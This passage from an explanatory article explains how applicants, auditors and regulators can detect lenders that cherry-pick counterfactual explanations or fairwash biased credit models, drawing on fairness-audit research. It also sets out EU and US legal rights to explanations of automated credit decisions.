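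Applicants can check a lender's explanations slightly better by pooling them, if they know what type of model the lender uses. Banks have long used linear scorecards, in which extra income always counts in the same direction. Suppose one applicant is told that she would have been approved with a higher income, and another that he would have been approved with a lower one. No linear model could produce both explanations, so the applicants would know that the lender's account is false or incomplete, though not what the lender left out.

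### With queries to the model

If Alice could run Bob's model, she could change the gender on her form and nothing else, and see the refusal turn into an approval. This would reveal what Bob had kept from her, that the decision depended on her gender. It wouldn't prove that he had cherry-picked, because it wouldn't reveal his ranking rule. For someone who already suspects a particular feature, a few queries are therefore much more useful than any attempt to detect cherry-picking.

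The weakness of this test is that the company normally provides the query interface and could connect it to a fairer model than the one that makes the real decisions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who has only this interface can't detect the switch, however many queries they make, because the substitute model's answers look just like those of an honest company with a fair model.

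They propose comparing the interface with a second source that the company can't tailor to the audit, such as what ordinary users see. They note that researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data-access interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

For the lender, the second source could be the decision letters of 100 real applicants, who let the auditor enter their forms into the test interface. Some results will differ even if the lender is honest, for instance because of typing errors. If q is the share of these innocent mismatches and the lender has altered a share γ of the interface's answers, then

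expected share of mismatches = γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

Suppose q is 5%. An honest lender would average about 5 mismatches in 100 and would have 10 or more only about 3% of the time, so 10 is a reasonable cut-off. If the lender altered 20% of the answers, the auditor would expect 23 mismatches and would almost certainly notice. If it altered 5%, she would expect between 9 and 10 and would notice only about half the time.

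Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit with census data. Their model predicted a high income for women at 0.24 times the rate for men, whereas US employment guidelines use 0.8 as the minimum for such ratios. An interface that changed about 32% of the women's negative results to positive could pass a single-source audit. The two-source audit had to infer gender from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. It detected the manipulation 70% of the time when 127 of its 750 queries were cross-checks.

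With around 340 cross-checks it detected the manipulation every time, but the margin of error on the ratio was 57%, so the auditor would know that the company had lied but have little idea how unfair the interface's model was. The 70% detection rate is also lower than the formula implies. With q at 5.8% and γ at 32%, an auditor should see about 43 mismatches in 127 instead of 7, which would be hard to miss. Anyone planning a real audit should probably assume the 70% rate.

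The auditor also has to estimate q without the company's help. If the company supplies the estimate, it can exaggerate the number of innocent mismatches and hide its altered answers among them. The company might also recognise the auditor when she uses its public website and treat her differently. It can't do this with letters that applicants received before the audit began.

### With the explanation procedure

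An auditor who can inspect the whole procedure can check whether an explanation really ranks first. The procedure consists of the model, the method that searches for counterfactuals, the random seeds and the ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues illustrate the importance of the ranking rule with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Her lender's search finds five sets of changes that would get her the loan:

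| Changes | Number of entries changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The distance in the last column treats each entry as a number between 0 and 1, so switching gender counts as 1 and a small rise in income counts as very little. If the rule is to change as few entries as possible, the lender has to show the first explanation, which reveals that gender matters. If the rule is to minimise the distance, the lender has to show the second, which has a slightly smaller distance and doesn't mention gender. Both rules are respectable, so a lender that sees all five explanations before announcing a rule can choose the rule that suits it, and an auditor who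 applies that rule will find nothing wrong.

Hinns and colleagues also ran experiments on the census income data. They used a random forest and DiCE, a tool that randomly alters a person's entries until the prediction changes. Their dishonest provider avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status.

The auditor, with full access to the stated procedure, could detect this if the stated rule was to minimise distance, because some explanations were visibly not the closest available. When the stated rule was to change as few entries as possible, there were no discrepancies among the first ten people because many explanations tied. Among the first 100 people, eight had an explanation that was worse than the best one by that rule. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random people has a 43% chance of finding no discrepancies, and would need to check 36 people to have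 a 95% chance of finding at least one.

With partial access, the auditor may have the code but not the random seeds, so she can't reproduce the exact explanations and has to compare averages. Hinns and colleagues ran the procedure with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, each time with and without the forbidden entries. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the explanations that avoided these entries changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better by the usual measure of quality. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first change that works, and ruling out some entries may lead it to a simpler one. Switching to another version of DiCE made more difference than changing the seed.

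These results come from a fairly erratic search tool. A method that always finds the best explanation under a fixed rule would leave a provider less freedom to choose the explanation, but the provider could still choose among several such methods.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing the procedure in advance is better than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. An auditor who reruns the procedure and gets the same explanation learns only that the procedure can produce it, since the provider may have tried twenty other seeds or settings without reporting them. The researchers recommend that providers publish all their settings, seeds and computing budgets, and that a policy determine the seeds in advance. They also want industries such as banking to agree on the ranking rule, the permitted changes and the search method.

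This is convincing, but a fixed procedure can also hide a bias. If an industry agreed to leave out features that applicants can't change, gender would never appear in an explanation, even if every lender followed the procedure honestly. A good standard would also require lenders to change each applicant's gender, rerun the model and report how many decisions change.

### With the full data

Someone with access to the full data can test directly whether a supplied set of examples is representative. There are several ways to measure how far a sample is from the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance looks at one entry at a time:

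KS distance = largest value, over all v, of |share of the sample at or below v − share of the data at or below v|

If 20% of the sample but 35% of all customers earn 30,000 or less, the KS distance for income is at least 0.15. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the smallest average distance the sampled customers would have to be moved to match the data. If everyone in the sample earned 2,000 more than a matching customer in the data, the distance would be 2,000. Unlike KS, the Wasserstein distance can compare whole records, so it can detect missing combinations such as self-employed people with low incomes. MMD, which MMD-critic minimises, can also compare whole records.

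None of these distances means much by itself, because even an honest sample differs a little from the data. The tester can set a threshold in four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the supplied sample and the full data.
2. Draw many random samples of the same size from the full data and measure the distance for each.
3. Find the distance that 95% of the random samples don't exceed.
4. Reject the supplied sample if its distance is larger.

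Suppose the tester looks only at type of employment. For an entry with two values, the KS distance is the difference between a value's share in the sample and its share in the full data, so a sample with no self-employed customers has a distance of 0.05. With 100 examples, about 97% of random samples have a distance of 0.04 or less, so the tester rejects the supplied sample. With ten examples, 60% of random samples also have no self-employed customers, so the supplied sample passes.

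*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how well such tests catch a company that submits an unrepresentative sample to make its model look fair. The company tries to raise the ratio between the two groups' approval rates to at least 0.8. The study uses seven datasets of 5,000 or 20,000 people and seven tests based on KS, Wasserstein, MMD and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure that FRAUD-Detect applies to error rates). Some tests compare whole records, and others compare only the protected group and the model's decisions.

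Some altered samples reached a ratio of 0.8 and passed all the tests on three of the seven datasets. Two of these datasets had true ratios of 0.67 and 0.69, so the sample needed only a small change. In the third, only about 1% of the outcomes were positive, so a few cases made a large difference to the ratio. The tests are therefore least reliable when the real unfairness is moderate or the outcome is rare.

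Altered samples were easier to detect when they were larger. On the census income data, where the true ratio was 0.30, the fairest-looking sample that passed had a ratio of 0.54 when it contained 10% of the data and 0.42 when it contained 20%. On the public health coverage data, some altered samples passed at 10% but none did at 20%.

Combining tests helped too. On three datasets, the Kullback–Leibler tests rejected every sample from five of the eight kinds of alteration, including some that a Wasserstein test might have passed. But rejecting a sample that fails any one of seven tests increases false alarms. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of honest samples and the tests are independent, an honest company would fail at least one about 30% of the time. These tests overlap, so the real rate is probably lower, but the tester should measure it by running all seven on random samples and raise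 the thresholds if it is too high.

For pictures and text, distances between raw values can be nearly meaningless. Two photos of the same face in different light may differ in almost every pixel. Lafargue and colleagues therefore also compared learned descriptors, the internal values an image-recognition network computes for each picture. In experiments with photos of celebrities, tests on raw pixels detected manipulation when the sample was 20% of the data. At 10%, they missed samples that made a very unfair model look almost perfectly fair. Tests on descriptors detected some of these smaller samples, especially when the descriptors came from larger networks, but missed most of them. Doubling the sample size evidently improved detection more than adding descriptors did.

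Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing both raw data and descriptors. This is sensible because a company that can guess which descriptors the tester will use could choose a sample that looks normal on those descriptors. The researchers didn't test their methods on text, but they suggest using descriptors from a language model such as BERT. Testing a lender's applications might require all of these, since applications often combine numbers with written statements.

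Anyone who has the full data can also calculate the approval ratio without a sample, so the representativeness tests are useful mainly for checking whether the company misled an earlier auditor, or whether the examples in an explanation resemble the rest of the data. The auditor's simplest protection is to draw the sample herself, or at least to be able to ask for more data.

### What a refused applicant can demand

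Most applicants have only the explanation, so it matters what the law allows them to ask for. In the European Union, the most useful decision so far concerns an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

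The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in February 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data were used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

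The court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and what Bob told Alice would mostly qualify as one. The duty to say which data the company used is therefore more useful to an applicant than a counterfactual, because an answer that left out gender would be incomplete. She should ask for the full list of data and how the company used each item, rather than accept one suggested change.

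If the company claims the answer contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade association Leaseurope notes that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it would probably matter most when a loan officer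 uses a model's score to make the final decision.

The dates are confusing because Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk, don't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, didn't change Article 86. Provisions that the amendment didn't postpone have applied since 2 August, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

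A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before that date, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems. Until a court settles this, the 2025 ruling is the safer basis for a request.

Regulators can demand much more than applicants can. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's data, order access to its AI systems and require explanations of them. It can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which makes cherry-picking riskier. But these powers cover only some systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

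In the United States, a refused applicant can expect only the short list of principal reasons described in the first section, and the lender doesn't have to explain how each one counted against her. A European applicant can ask how the lender used each item of her data.
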